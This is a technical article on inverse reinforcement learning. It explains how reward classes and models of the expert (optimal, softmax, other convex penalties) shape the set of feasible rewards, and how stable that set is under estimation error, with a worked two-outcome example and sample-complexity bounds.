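# Reward function classes in inverse reinforcement learning and the set of rewards they leave feasible

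## What the feasible reward set is and what a reward class does to it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical description of a goal, from the behaviour of an expert who pursues that goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is useful when a task, such as driving a car or flying a helicopter, is easier to demonstrate than to describe. It is also useful when an engineer wants to apply the expert's goal in a new environment instead of copying the expert's movements.

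Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If two rewards lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can separate them, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Demonstrations identify only the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that fits them. Researchers usually narrow this set by assuming something about the reward in advance, such as that it depends only on the state or that it stays the same over time. Such an assumption defines a reward class, and different classes affect the set very differently.

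### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has finite sets of states s and actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, and a reward r(s, a), the number an agent receives for taking action a in state s. The environment is the MDP without its reward. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps or runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. In the first case, rewards and policies may also depend on the time step.

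A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and the expert policy is the policy of whoever demonstrates. Under a given policy, the value function V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s. The quantity Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent who takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

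The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse action a is than following the policy from the same state. A policy is optimal exactly when none of its advantages is positive. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices, the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy. So an optimal policy takes only actions with advantage zero, and every other action has advantage zero or less.

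### The set of rewards that fit

Now suppose the environment and the expert's policy are known, but the reward is not. A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of feasible rewards using the conditions on the advantages just stated. For a fixed environment and policy, these conditions are linear in the reward.

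Definitions of the feasible set differ slightly in how they treat states the expert never reaches. Stricter definitions require the expert's policy to be optimal in those states too. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) drops that requirement and compares only expected total reward from the starting state, which gives a larger set.

If the expert is optimal and the reward class is unrestricted, the feasible set always contains more than one reward. It includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. It also includes every positive multiple of a feasible reward, because multiplying a reward by a positive number scales all the advantages by that number and leaves their signs unchanged.

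Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ of the state, with Φ equal to zero once the episode is over, and set

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel in pairs along any path. The agent gains Φ on arriving in a state and loses the same amount on leaving it, so the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect. Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same.

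Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive rescaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. This second result concerns all environments at once. Within one known environment, more transformations preserve the optimal policy, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For instance, lowering the reward of an action that the expert never takes is generally neither rescaling nor shaping, but it leaves the expert's policy optimal.

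### A two-outcome example

An environment with three states is small enough that we can write down its whole feasible reward set. The one used here is a simplified version of an environment in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023).

The expert starts in s0 and has two actions. Action a1 leads to state s+ with probability p and otherwise to state s−. Action a2 leads to s+ or s− with probability 1/2 each. States s+ and s− each have only one action, which gives the expert that state's reward and ends the episode. There is no discounting, all rewards lie in [−1, 1], and the expert chooses a1.

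A reward function here is just four numbers: r(s0,a1), r(s0,a2), r(s+) and r(s−). Choosing a1 brings an expected total of

r(s0,a1) + p r(s+) + (1 − p) r(s−),

and choosing a2 brings

r(s0,a2) + (1/2) r(s+) + (1/2) r(s−).

The expert's choice is optimal when the first total is at least as large as the second. Subtracting gives the feasibility condition:

r(s0,a1) − r(s0,a2) + (p − 1/2)(r(s+) − r(s−)) ≥ 0.

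The left-hand side, which we call D, is the amount by which the value of a1 exceeds that of a2. Nothing else constrains the reward. The agent has no choice of action in s+ or s−, so the stricter and looser definitions of feasibility also agree here.

The condition is weak. It leaves exactly half of the four-dimensional box of possible rewards feasible, whatever p is, because flipping the sign of all four numbers flips the sign of D. Some of the feasible rewards are odd. Here are four that are feasible when p = 0.7, with the value of D that each would have if p later changed to 0.3.

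| Reward | r(s0,a1) | r(s0,a2) | r(s+) | r(s−) | D at p = 0.7 | D at p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes only | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Action only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Action against outcome | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Under the last reward, s+ is the worse outcome, but the expert still heads for it because a1 itself has such a high reward. The two middle rows are potential shapings of each other at p = 0.7. The potential Φ(s+) = 1, Φ(s−) = −1 and Φ(s0) = 0 turns "outcomes only" into "action only".

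At p = 0.3 those two rows imply different optimal behavior for the expert. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because Ng, Harada and Russell attach the shaping term to the transition, so that it depends on the state where the agent lands. Averaging the term into a reward r(s, a) produces the number 0.4, which is computed from the old probabilities and doesn't change when they do. The two ways of writing a reward are interchangeable for a single environment, as Cao and colleagues observe, but not after the environment changes.

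The right-hand column also shows why the ambiguity matters. Any reward under which a1 is strictly better, including those in the last three rows, is enough if the aim is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour at p = 0.7, but predicting the expert's behaviour at p = 0.3 requires knowing which of these rewards is right. Cao and colleagues connect this with the Lucas critique, an old argument in economics that a pattern fitted to people's decisions under one policy regime will mislead once the regime changes, because the decisions change with it.

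### Optimal experts and softmax experts

So far the expert has been optimal, and one observed choice has given one inequality. If an optimal expert sometimes took a1 and sometimes a2, the result would be an equation, D = 0, because both actions would need zero advantage. But an optimal expert typically has one best action per state, and then we can't tell from the data how bad the alternatives are. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, give this as the reason a reward recovered in one environment may fail in another.

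The other common model is the softmax expert, who maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy. Entropy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), measures how random the choice is, and the positive number λ sets how much randomness is worth. If Q and V now include these future entropy bonuses as well, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Every action has some positive probability, and better actions have more. As λ goes to zero the expert turns into an optimal one. Taking logarithms gives

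Q(s, a) − V(s) = λ log π(a | s),

which is an equation for every state and action. Action frequencies now reveal exactly how much worse each alternative is. In the two-outcome example the equations boil down to

D = λ log(π(a1 | s0) / π(a2 | s0)).

With λ = 1, an expert who takes a1 about 60% of the time has a D of about 0.4. Both middle rows of the table remain feasible. "Action against outcome" is ruled out because it would put the frequency of a1 at about 65%. The zero reward, like any other constant reward, is ruled out because it would make the expert choose evenly. Constant rewards are the textbook proof that IRL is ill-posed, but *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that this example gives the wrong impression, because it does not carry over to maximum-entropy models such as this one.

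Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the reward remain free once the policy is known. With n states and k actions in each, a reward has nk unknown entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. Cao and colleagues show that the remaining n numbers, one per state, are the values V(s), and that exactly one reward fits the policy for each choice of value function. Two rewards that fit the same softmax expert therefore always differ by potential shaping. In the example, there are four rewards and one observed frequency, which leaves three free numbers.

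The extra precision comes from the model of the expert, so it is only as reliable as that model. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is known. If it isn't, the data determine only the ratio of D to λ, and the scale of the reward is again undetermined. If a person sometimes picks a2 out of habit or inattention, the formula will still convert the frequencies of their choices into rewards. Skalse and colleagues separately treat a similar model, the Boltzmann-rational expert, which applies the same exponential formula to ordinary optimal advantages, with no entropy in the future values. "Softmax expert" here always means the entropy maximiser. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the softmax expert with rewards that are linear in their parameters and a learner that selects the environments in which to watch the expert.

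*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the optimal model, but without modelling randomness. It assumes only that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by at most a declared amount ε. For a demonstrator who takes a1 in the example, the condition is again an inequality, but relaxed to D ≥ −ε.

### From picking one reward to describing all of them

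The inverse question is older than machine learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, looked for the criterion function or functions that lead to a given optimal policy. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, looked for all performance indices that make a given control law optimal.

So the problem concerned a set from the start, though Kalman restricted it to quadratic losses with constant coefficients. His main theorem is that a stable control law is optimal for some loss in this class if and only if its return difference, a measure of the effect of feedback, has absolute value at least one at every frequency.

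Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in machine learning in 1998 and, as Cao and colleagues note, already observed that it is ill-posed. Two years later, Ng and Russell characterised the full set of feasible rewards, using inequalities for rewards that depend only on the state. They treated the size of this set as a defect, which they called degeneracy, and proposed a heuristic that picks the reward that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. Many later algorithms also pick a reward from the set but use a different rule, such as maximum entropy.

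In 2021, Metelli and colleagues shifted the object of study from the single reward an IRL algorithm returns to the whole feasible set. They describe an IRL algorithm as a choice function that takes an environment and an expert policy and returns one member of this set. They left that choice for later because errors in the estimated environment distort the set before any choice is made. Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set the most common framework in the theory of IRL, but they also prove that, without additional assumptions, it cannot be learned efficiently when the state space is large.

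### Intersecting the set with a reward class

An assumption about the reward removes members from the feasible set rather than selecting one. Let R be the set of all feasible rewards and C a reward class, meaning the rewards considered possible before seeing any behaviour. The rewards that remain are the intersection R ∩ C. In their 2023 paper, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli write state-only rewards, time-homogeneous rewards and rewards with a margin in this form. The margin case fits this definition only loosely, because the required gap between the expert's action and worse ones depends on the expert's policy. The bound [−1, 1] in the two-outcome example also defines a reward class.

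R ∩ C can never be larger than R, and a narrower class never leaves more rewards than a wider one, but a smaller set is not automatically better. Kim and colleagues intersect constraints from many demonstrators, and their set also shrinks as demonstrators are added. Yet a constant reward can satisfy all of these constraints, and it is useless for telling good behaviour from bad. The size of R ∩ C alone is therefore less informative than its dimension, its shape, whether it is empty, and how stable it is when the environment and the expert's policy are only estimates.

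Dimension is the number of independent directions in which a reward can move without leaving the set. Inequalities usually do not reduce the dimension. In the two-outcome example, the optimal expert's set has all four dimensions, while the softmax expert's set has three. A softmax expert's set normally has dimension at least one, because adding the same number to every reward does not change the policy. If the dimension is exactly one, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

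The shape of the feasible set also depends on the expert. Without bounds on the reward, the set for an optimal expert is a convex cone with its tip at the zero reward, so adding two feasible rewards or scaling one up gives another feasible reward. Kim and colleagues describe this cone geometrically. Each policy has an occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. The policy's expected total reward is, up to a constant factor, the inner product of the reward with that measure. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a body with flat faces. A reward is feasible when no point of the polytope lies further in the reward's direction than the expert's point, and such directions form the normal cone at that point. Bounds on the reward then cut the cone down to a polytope. For a softmax expert, the unbounded set is a plane of shaped rewards, which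 does not contain the zero reward unless the expert chooses all actions with equal probability.

Whether the intersection is empty also depends on the model of the expert. If the expert is optimal, the intersection is never empty for a class that contains the zero reward, because every constant reward fits every optimal expert. This is not guaranteed for a softmax expert. In the two-outcome example, no constant reward fits a softmax expert who prefers a1 even slightly, so the intersection is empty for the class of constant rewards.

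Measuring stability requires a distance between sets of rewards. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any single entry. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is then the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. Both directions are needed because an estimate can lie inside the true set and still miss much of it. In the two-outcome example, an estimate containing only the zero reward lies inside the optimal expert's set but is at distance 1 from it, because it misses rewards with entries of size 1. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) compares the two directions of a similar criterion to recall and precision. For recall, every possible true reward should have a close match in the estimate, and for precision, every reward in the estimate should be close to some possible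 true reward.

The feasible set is Lipschitz continuous if the distance between the true and estimated sets is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the environment and the expert's policy. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved that this holds when the expert is optimal and rewards are bounded but otherwise unrestricted. It may not hold for R ∩ C, the feasible rewards that belong to a class C. By continuity of the unrestricted sets, each reward in the true R ∩ C has a close neighbour in the estimated feasible set, but that neighbour may lie outside C. The closest estimated reward inside C can then be far away, however small the error in the environment, and sometimes there is none.

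## Bounded rewards with no other restriction

The widest class in common use contains every reward function with values in [−1, 1]. The reward may depend on the state, the action and the time step in any way. Narrower classes, such as state-only rewards, are subsets of this one, so it is the natural baseline for judging the benefits and drawbacks of a further restriction.

If the expert is optimal, the bound restricts only the scale of the feasible rewards. Dividing a feasible reward by a large enough number brings all its values into [−1, 1], and the expert remains optimal. This doesn't work for a softmax expert, whose choices depend on the scale of the reward.

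### The explicit form for an optimal expert

Ng and Russell's conditions make it easy to check whether a given reward is feasible, but they don't directly show what feasible rewards look like. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues rewrote the conditions as a formula that generates the whole feasible set, and Lindner and colleagues adapted the formula to tasks with a fixed number of steps H.

The derivation is short. Q_h(s, a) is the immediate reward at step h plus the expected value of the next state. Solving for the reward, then adding and subtracting V_h(s), gives

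r_h(s, a) = [Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)] + V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)].

The expectation E is over the next state s′, and V_{H+1} is zero because nothing follows the last step. The square bracket is the advantage. For an optimal expert it is zero for every action the expert takes and zero or less for the others. Let ζ_h(s, a) ≥ 0 be the size of that shortfall. Then

r_h(s, a) = −ζ_h(s, a) · 1{expert never takes a} + V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)],

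where 1{…} equals one if the statement in braces is true for that state and step, and zero otherwise. (Some papers write A for ζ, which is the advantage with its sign reversed.) With an infinite horizon and discounting, the time indices disappear and γ multiplies the expectation.

Conversely, any function V and any non-negative ζ define a reward under which the expert is optimal. At the last step, the expert's actions all give reward V_H(s), so V_H is the value function. One step earlier, the expert's actions give V_{H−1}(s) − E[V_H(s′)] immediately and E[V_H(s′)] afterwards, which adds up to V_{H−1}(s). Any other action yields ζ less. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

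The V terms are potential shaping applied to the zero reward. Metelli and colleagues observe that they depend on the environment but not on the expert, and that the reverse is true of the ζ term. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore affects only the V terms.

With n states, k actions and horizon H, a reward has Hnk entries. If the expert takes only one action in each state at each step, V has Hn free numbers and ζ has Hn(k − 1). These add up to Hnk, so the feasible set has full dimension. Each additional action the expert takes removes one free number from ζ and lowers the dimension by one.

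The formula also shows that the unbounded cone is shaped like a wedge, because it extends forever in both directions along the shaping terms but stops at zero along the ζ terms. Bounding the rewards keeps only the part of the wedge that lies inside a box. In the two-outcome example, V has three values, one for each state, and D is the only ζ, so the wedge is the half-space D ≥ 0.

The zero reward has every ζ equal to zero, so it is feasible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expert who takes every optimal action. Any action this expert avoids must be strictly worse, so its ζ must be positive, and the zero reward is infeasible unless the expert takes every action in every state. They also prove that under any other rule for choosing among optimal actions, the expert's policy doesn't always determine which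 policies are optimal. For example, an expert who picks a1 when both actions are equally good has the same policy as one for whom a1 is strictly better.

### The explicit form for a softmax expert

For a softmax expert the bracket in the derivation is no longer an unknown shortfall. It equals λ log π(a | s), which the observed frequencies reveal. With discounting, the same steps give

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

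Only v remains free, and Cao and colleagues prove that whatever v one picks turns out to be the expert's value function. The proof has one nontrivial step. Let g(s) be the gap between the true value function and v, divided by λ. Substituting the formula into the equation for the value function leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)),

with the outer sum over actions and the inner one over next states. The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, and each exponent is γ times an average of g. Hence the largest value of g is at most γ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero or less, since γ is below 1. The smallest value is likewise at least γ times itself, so it is zero or more. Therefore g is zero everywhere.

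This confirms the earlier count of n free numbers. An optimal expert who takes one action per state leaves the same n shaping directions free, plus n(k − 1) one-sided directions in ζ. The softmax model removes only the one-sided directions.

Setting v to zero gives r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), the reward of an expert who cares only about the present. This reward fits any softmax expert, including one who plans far ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly use it, up to a constant, and so assume that the demonstrator is myopic. In the two-outcome example, this reward implies that the expert chooses a1 only for the action itself, although a wish to reach s+ would explain the choice equally well.

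A second environment can separate the two explanations. At p = 0.6 the expert's frequencies reveal

r(s0,a1) − r(s0,a2) + 0.1 (r(s+) − r(s−)),

and at p = 0.8 they reveal the same expression with 0.3 in place of 0.1. Subtracting one from the other yields the difference between the outcomes, and then the difference between the actions. Cao and colleagues prove a general version: two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, identify the reward up to a constant.

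Bounding the rewards can leave the feasible set empty for a softmax expert, which can't happen for an optimal expert. At p = 0.6, D is at most 2.2 for any reward in [−1, 1]. With λ = 1, an expert with D = 2.2 takes a1 about 90% of the time. If the expert takes a1 more often than that, no bounded reward is feasible, and rescaling a larger reward to fit the bound doesn't help because it changes the frequencies. The bound is therefore a substantive assumption about a softmax expert, and whether it holds depends on λ.

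The logarithm also makes D sensitive to small errors in the estimated frequencies of rare actions. Estimating 1% for an action the expert takes 2% of the time changes D by about 0.7λ, while estimating 49% for one taken 50% of the time changes it by only 0.04λ. An action that never appears in the data has an estimated frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite, so it cannot be a reward.

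### Penalties other than entropy

An expert can have a taste for randomness without having a taste for entropy specifically. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise expected reward minus any convex penalty f. The penalty is a function of the occupancy measure μ, the discounted frequencies of the state-action pairs. If f is smooth at the expert's μ, their result says that the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

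slope of f at μ + potential shaping − ζ(s, a) · 1{expert never takes a}.

The optimal expert and the softmax expert are both special cases. If f is zero, the slope is zero and the remaining terms give the formula for an optimal expert. If f is λ times negative entropy, the slope is λ log π(a | s), and the last term disappears because the expert takes every action with positive probability.

Because of that last term, identification up to shaping can fail for other penalties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy penalty of weight 1, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time. With the penalty (π(a1)² + π(a2)²)/2 instead, the expert takes it every time. Lowering the worse action's reward then leaves the expert's policy unchanged, so the size of the gap between the rewards cannot be identified from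 the policy.

For the quadratic expert, a reward gap below 1 equals the difference between the two action probabilities, so the data identify it exactly. Every gap of 1 or more produces the same behaviour, so in that case the data establish only that the gap is at least 1.

Entropy avoids this because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. However bad an action is, giving it a tiny probability adds more in entropy than it loses in reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any smooth penalty whose slope grows without limit in this way preserves identification up to shaping, provided no other constraint is active. Relative entropy meets this condition, but the quadratic penalty and sparse Tsallis entropy, which lets experts drop bad actions completely, do not.

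Constraints on the expert's behaviour have a similar effect even with entropy. Suppose that in the same example a safety rule limits the better action to 75% of choices. The expert would otherwise take it 88% of the time, so the rule binds, and any larger reward for that action leads to the same behaviour. An observer unaware of the rule would compute a reward gap of log 3, about 1.1, from the observed frequencies. The true gap is 2, which is outside the set that this observer computes.

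These results make the n-dimensional feasible set look rather fragile. No finite set of demonstrations can distinguish an action with probability zero from a very rare one, yet the first constrains the reward by an inequality and the second by an equation. Which constraint applies depends on the model of the expert, not on the reward class.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward can also depend on the next state, as r(s, a, s′). Within one environment, only the reward's average over s′ affects the expert, so rewards of this form explain no behaviour that r(s, a) cannot, but they can vary in many more ways.

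Skalse and colleagues call a change to the reward an S′-redistribution if it leaves all these averages the same. It may raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another to compensate. Rewards on impossible transitions can take any value. Skalse and Abate prove that two such rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by shaping and S′-redistribution. The reward now has n²k entries, but the policy still gives only n(k − 1) equations, so the dimension of the feasible set rises from n to n²k − n(k − 1). With 10 states and 4 actions, it rises from 10 to 370.

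The additional freedom is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that if the environment changes, two feasible rewards can disagree as much as possible. Their distance between rewards ignores scale, shaping and redistribution, and reaches its maximum of 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. If the transition probabilities change at all, the feasible rewards for any observed policy include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

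The two-outcome example shows how this happens and why a bound on the reward matters. Let p = 0.6, and let c be any number. Add 0.4c to the reward for reaching s+ by a1, and subtract 0.6c from the reward for reaching s− by a1. These changes cancel on average, but if p falls to 0.59, the value of a1 drops by 0.01c. With c = 1,000 the drop is 10, which outweighs whatever the expert's behaviour revealed.

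Rewards in [−1, 1] rule out such a large c. In this environment, a change of size x in p can alter D by at most 4x if rewards depend on the next state, and by at most 2x if they don't. An expert with D = 0.4 at p = 0.6 still prefers a1 at p = 0.59 under every feasible reward. The theorem of Skalse and Abate does not bound the rewards, so it is less informative about small environmental changes when the rewards are known to be moderate in size.

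Limiting rewards to functions of state and action, r(s, a), doesn't solve the transfer problem either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with more than one state and no restriction on the reward class, the feasible rewards can't all lead to the same behaviour in every nearby environment and under every safety threshold. For penalties like entropy, such agreement would require identifying the reward up to a constant.

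### How far the set moves

In practice, the transition probabilities and the expert's policy are estimated. For an optimal expert, Metelli and colleagues (2023) studied how much estimation errors can change the feasible set, measured by the Hausdorff distance between the true set R and the estimated set R̂.

Earlier papers used weaker criteria. According to Metelli and colleagues, the guarantees from 2021 and 2022 concern a reference pair of rewards, one from each set, rather than the worst case over both sets. Kim and colleagues bound only one direction of the Hausdorff distance, from the rewards that fit imperfect demonstrators to the set that fits an optimal expert. Their bound is a constant times the largest amount by which any reward that fits the imperfect demonstrators violates the optimal expert's inequalities. The constant depends on the environment, and they show only that it exists.

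The theorem of Metelli and colleagues covers both directions and has an explicit constant:

distance between R and R̂ ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

Here ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(H − h + 1) × (support error + ‖P − P̂‖₁).

The support error is 1 if the expert sometimes takes the action but the estimated policy never does, or vice versa, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The factor in front is the number of steps left, because an early transition error affects more future reward. Since 2ρ/(1 + ρ) is at most 2ρ, the feasible set is Lipschitz continuous in this measure of error.

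The proof takes a reward that is feasible in the true environment and modifies it to be feasible in the estimated one. If the support is correct, the proof keeps V and ζ and recomputes the reward with P̂ in place of P. By the explicit form, the new reward is feasible in the estimated environment. Each entry changes by the error in the expected next value, which is small because the bound on rewards also bounds V.

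However, the repaired reward may fall outside the box. For example, if p = 0.6, its estimate is 0.4, and the reward is 1 for both actions, 1 for s+ and −1 for s−, the repair raises r(s0,a1) from 1 to 1.4. Metelli and colleagues also construct a two-state task with ten steps in which a repaired entry is −9. The earlier error bounds of 2021 and 2022 used this kind of repair, so they didn't guarantee a bounded result.

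The 2023 proof adds a second step, dividing the whole reward by 1 + ε, where ε is the largest change the repair makes to any entry. This brings the reward back into the box and keeps it feasible, because positive rescaling never affects optimality. In the example, dividing by 1.4 gives 1 for a1, about 0.71 for a2 and ±0.71 for the outcomes. The repair changes each entry by at most ε, the shrinking changes it by at most another ε, and dividing by 1 + ε gives the form of the bound.

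Both changes to the reward may be impossible in a narrower class. The correction can differ between actions, which rewards that depend only on the state don't allow, and between time steps, which rewards that stay constant over time don't allow. Shrinking the reward can violate a required margin.

The theorem would be false if rewards were unbounded. A reward in one half-space can be arbitrarily far from a different half-space, so if some reward is 0.18 away from the other set, a thousand times that reward is about 180 away. With rewards in [−1, 1], the distance can never exceed 1, because both sets contain the zero reward and no entry is further than 1 from zero. The theorem is therefore informative only when ρ is below 1. In a task with 100 steps, this requires the transition errors at the first step to add up to less than 0.01 for every state and action.

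**Why only the support matters.** An optimal expert who mixes a1 and a2 gives the equation D = 0, and it makes no difference whether a2's share is half or 1%. Never taking a2 gives only D ≥ 0, which is a much larger set. At p = 0.6 the reward with 1 for a1, −1 for a2, 1 for s+ and −1 for s− satisfies D ≥ 0, but its nearest neighbour with D = 0 is the zero reward, at distance 1. So an arbitrarily small change in the expert's probabilities can move the set by the greatest possible distance. The feasible set is Lipschitz continuous in the support of the policy and discontinuous in the probabilities themselves. (Lindner and colleagues state an error bound that uses the difference in probabilities. It agrees with the support error if both policies are deterministic, but this example shows that it is too small when they aren't.)

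The theorem tells us nothing useful when the support contains such errors. One wrong entry makes ρ at least 1, so the theorem only bounds the distance by 1 or more, which is always true. The proof also contains a mistake. It bounds ζ by the number of remaining steps, but with rewards between −1 and 1 the shortfall can be twice that. The theorem still holds because the mistake matters only when the support is wrong, and the bound is then true anyway.

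The 2021 analysis by Metelli and colleagues shows that some errors in estimating the expert's support do more harm than others. If the estimate misses some of the expert's actions but includes at least one per state, it imposes too few equations. The estimated set still contains a close match for every true reward, but it also contains many other rewards. Ruling those out requires finding every action the expert takes. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so an estimate that includes one expert action per state includes them all.

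In the two-outcome example, suppose the true p is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.4. The worst reward for the estimate has r(s0,a1) = −0.1, r(s0,a2) = 0.1, r(s+) = 1 and r(s−) = −1. At p = 0.6 it is just feasible, with D = 0. At p = 0.4, D is −0.4. To restore feasibility while keeping the largest change to any entry as small as possible, all four numbers must move by the same amount t, each in the direction that raises D. This raises D by t + t + 0.1t + 0.1t = 2.2t, so t must be 0.4/2.2, or about 0.18. By symmetry, the other direction gives the same number, so the Hausdorff distance is about 0.18.

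The absolute errors in the next-state probabilities of a1 are both 0.2, so they sum to 0.4. There are two steps, so ρ is 0.8 and the theorem's bound is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. The bound holds but is nearly five times the actual value, and this ratio approaches eight for very small errors around p = 1/2.

Part of the slack comes from the factor H − h + 1. The next state has only one step left, so a factor of 1 would have been enough for the transition error and given about 0.57. The rest comes from the repair, which puts the whole correction on r(s0,a1) and then shrinks everything, whereas the closest reward spreads the correction over all four entries. The theorem is best read as a guarantee that small errors have small effects, not as an estimate of their size.

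### How many samples the set requires

The theorem turns a question about sets of rewards into one about estimating probabilities. Metelli and colleagues (2023) assume a generative model, which lets the learner query any state, action and time step and receive a random next state and an expert action. The goal is a Hausdorff distance of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their algorithm simply samples every combination equally often until its confidence bounds are small enough. The number of samples follows almost directly from the Lipschitz bound. After m samples, the total error in a distribution over n next states is of order √((n + log(1/δ))/m). Multiplying by H and requiring the result to be below ε gives m of order H²(n + log(1/δ))/ε². There are Hnk combinations to sample, so the total is of order

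H³nk (log(1/δ) + n) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's notation, with S states and A actions, this is H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε². If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool samples across steps, and H³ becomes H².

The additional n in the parentheses comes from estimating the whole set of feasible rewards. For a single reward fixed in advance, V is fixed too, and the learner only has to estimate one average, E[V(s′)], for each state and action. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst reward in the set, which can have any V within the bounds, so the learner must estimate the full distribution over next states.

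Metelli and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. The lower bound combines two constructions. In both, the expert always takes an action a0 and the learner knows this, so the only difficulty is learning the environment.

The first construction gives the log(1/δ) term and closely resembles the two-outcome example. All actions lead to s+ or s− with equal probability, except possibly one that reaches s+ slightly more often. The agent stays in s+ or s− for the rest of the task, so a small difference in probability has an effect up to H times as large. If a reward favours s+, a0 can be optimal only if the unusual action carries a penalty. The learner must therefore identify this action, which requires detecting a bias of order ε/H. Doing so with error probability δ takes about H²log(1/δ)/ε² samples for each of the k actions. Repeating the problem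 at n states and H steps multiplies the number of samples by nH.

The second construction gives the term with the extra n. Action a0 leads to roughly n next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, in a pattern the learner doesn't know. For any such pattern, there is a reward that equals 1 in the more likely states and −1 in the less likely ones, so the pattern affects which rewards are feasible. Exponentially many patterns differ from each other in a substantial number of places, so identifying one takes a number of bits proportional to n. Each sample provides only about ε²/H² bits. Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably a learner can identify one of many hypotheses from limited information, then implies that the learner needs on the order of nH²/ε² samples per action.

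The two bounds match in order but not in their constants, which are 8 in the upper bound and at most 1/2048 in the lower one. The lower bound also applies only to tasks with at least 9 states and 12 steps. Neither bound is much use for predicting how many samples a particular application needs.

If the expert's policy is also unknown, the learner has to find its support. Metelli and colleagues assume that every action the expert takes has probability at least π_min. Finding the support then adds a term of order nH log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) to the number of samples, again up to logarithmic factors, plus nH samples to see each state at each step once. The term doesn't depend on ε, because missing an action moves the feasible set far no matter how accurate the rest of the estimate is. Without such a lower bound, no number of samples would be enough, since the expert could always have an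 even rarer action.

The guarantee extends to planning. If every reward in one set has a match within ε in the other, then a policy that is optimal for an estimated reward loses at most 2Hε in value under the matching true reward. This factor of H explains why the bound of Lindner and colleagues contains H⁵ while the later one contains H³. They measure error in total value over the task, so the rewards have to be more accurate by a factor of order H, and the number of samples grows with the square of the accuracy. But the matching reward can be any feasible reward, not necessarily the expert's own. An algorithm that always returns the zero reward satisfies the guarantee with zero error. Metelli and colleagues leave open how accuracy for the set relates to accuracy for the single reward that a practical algorithm selects.

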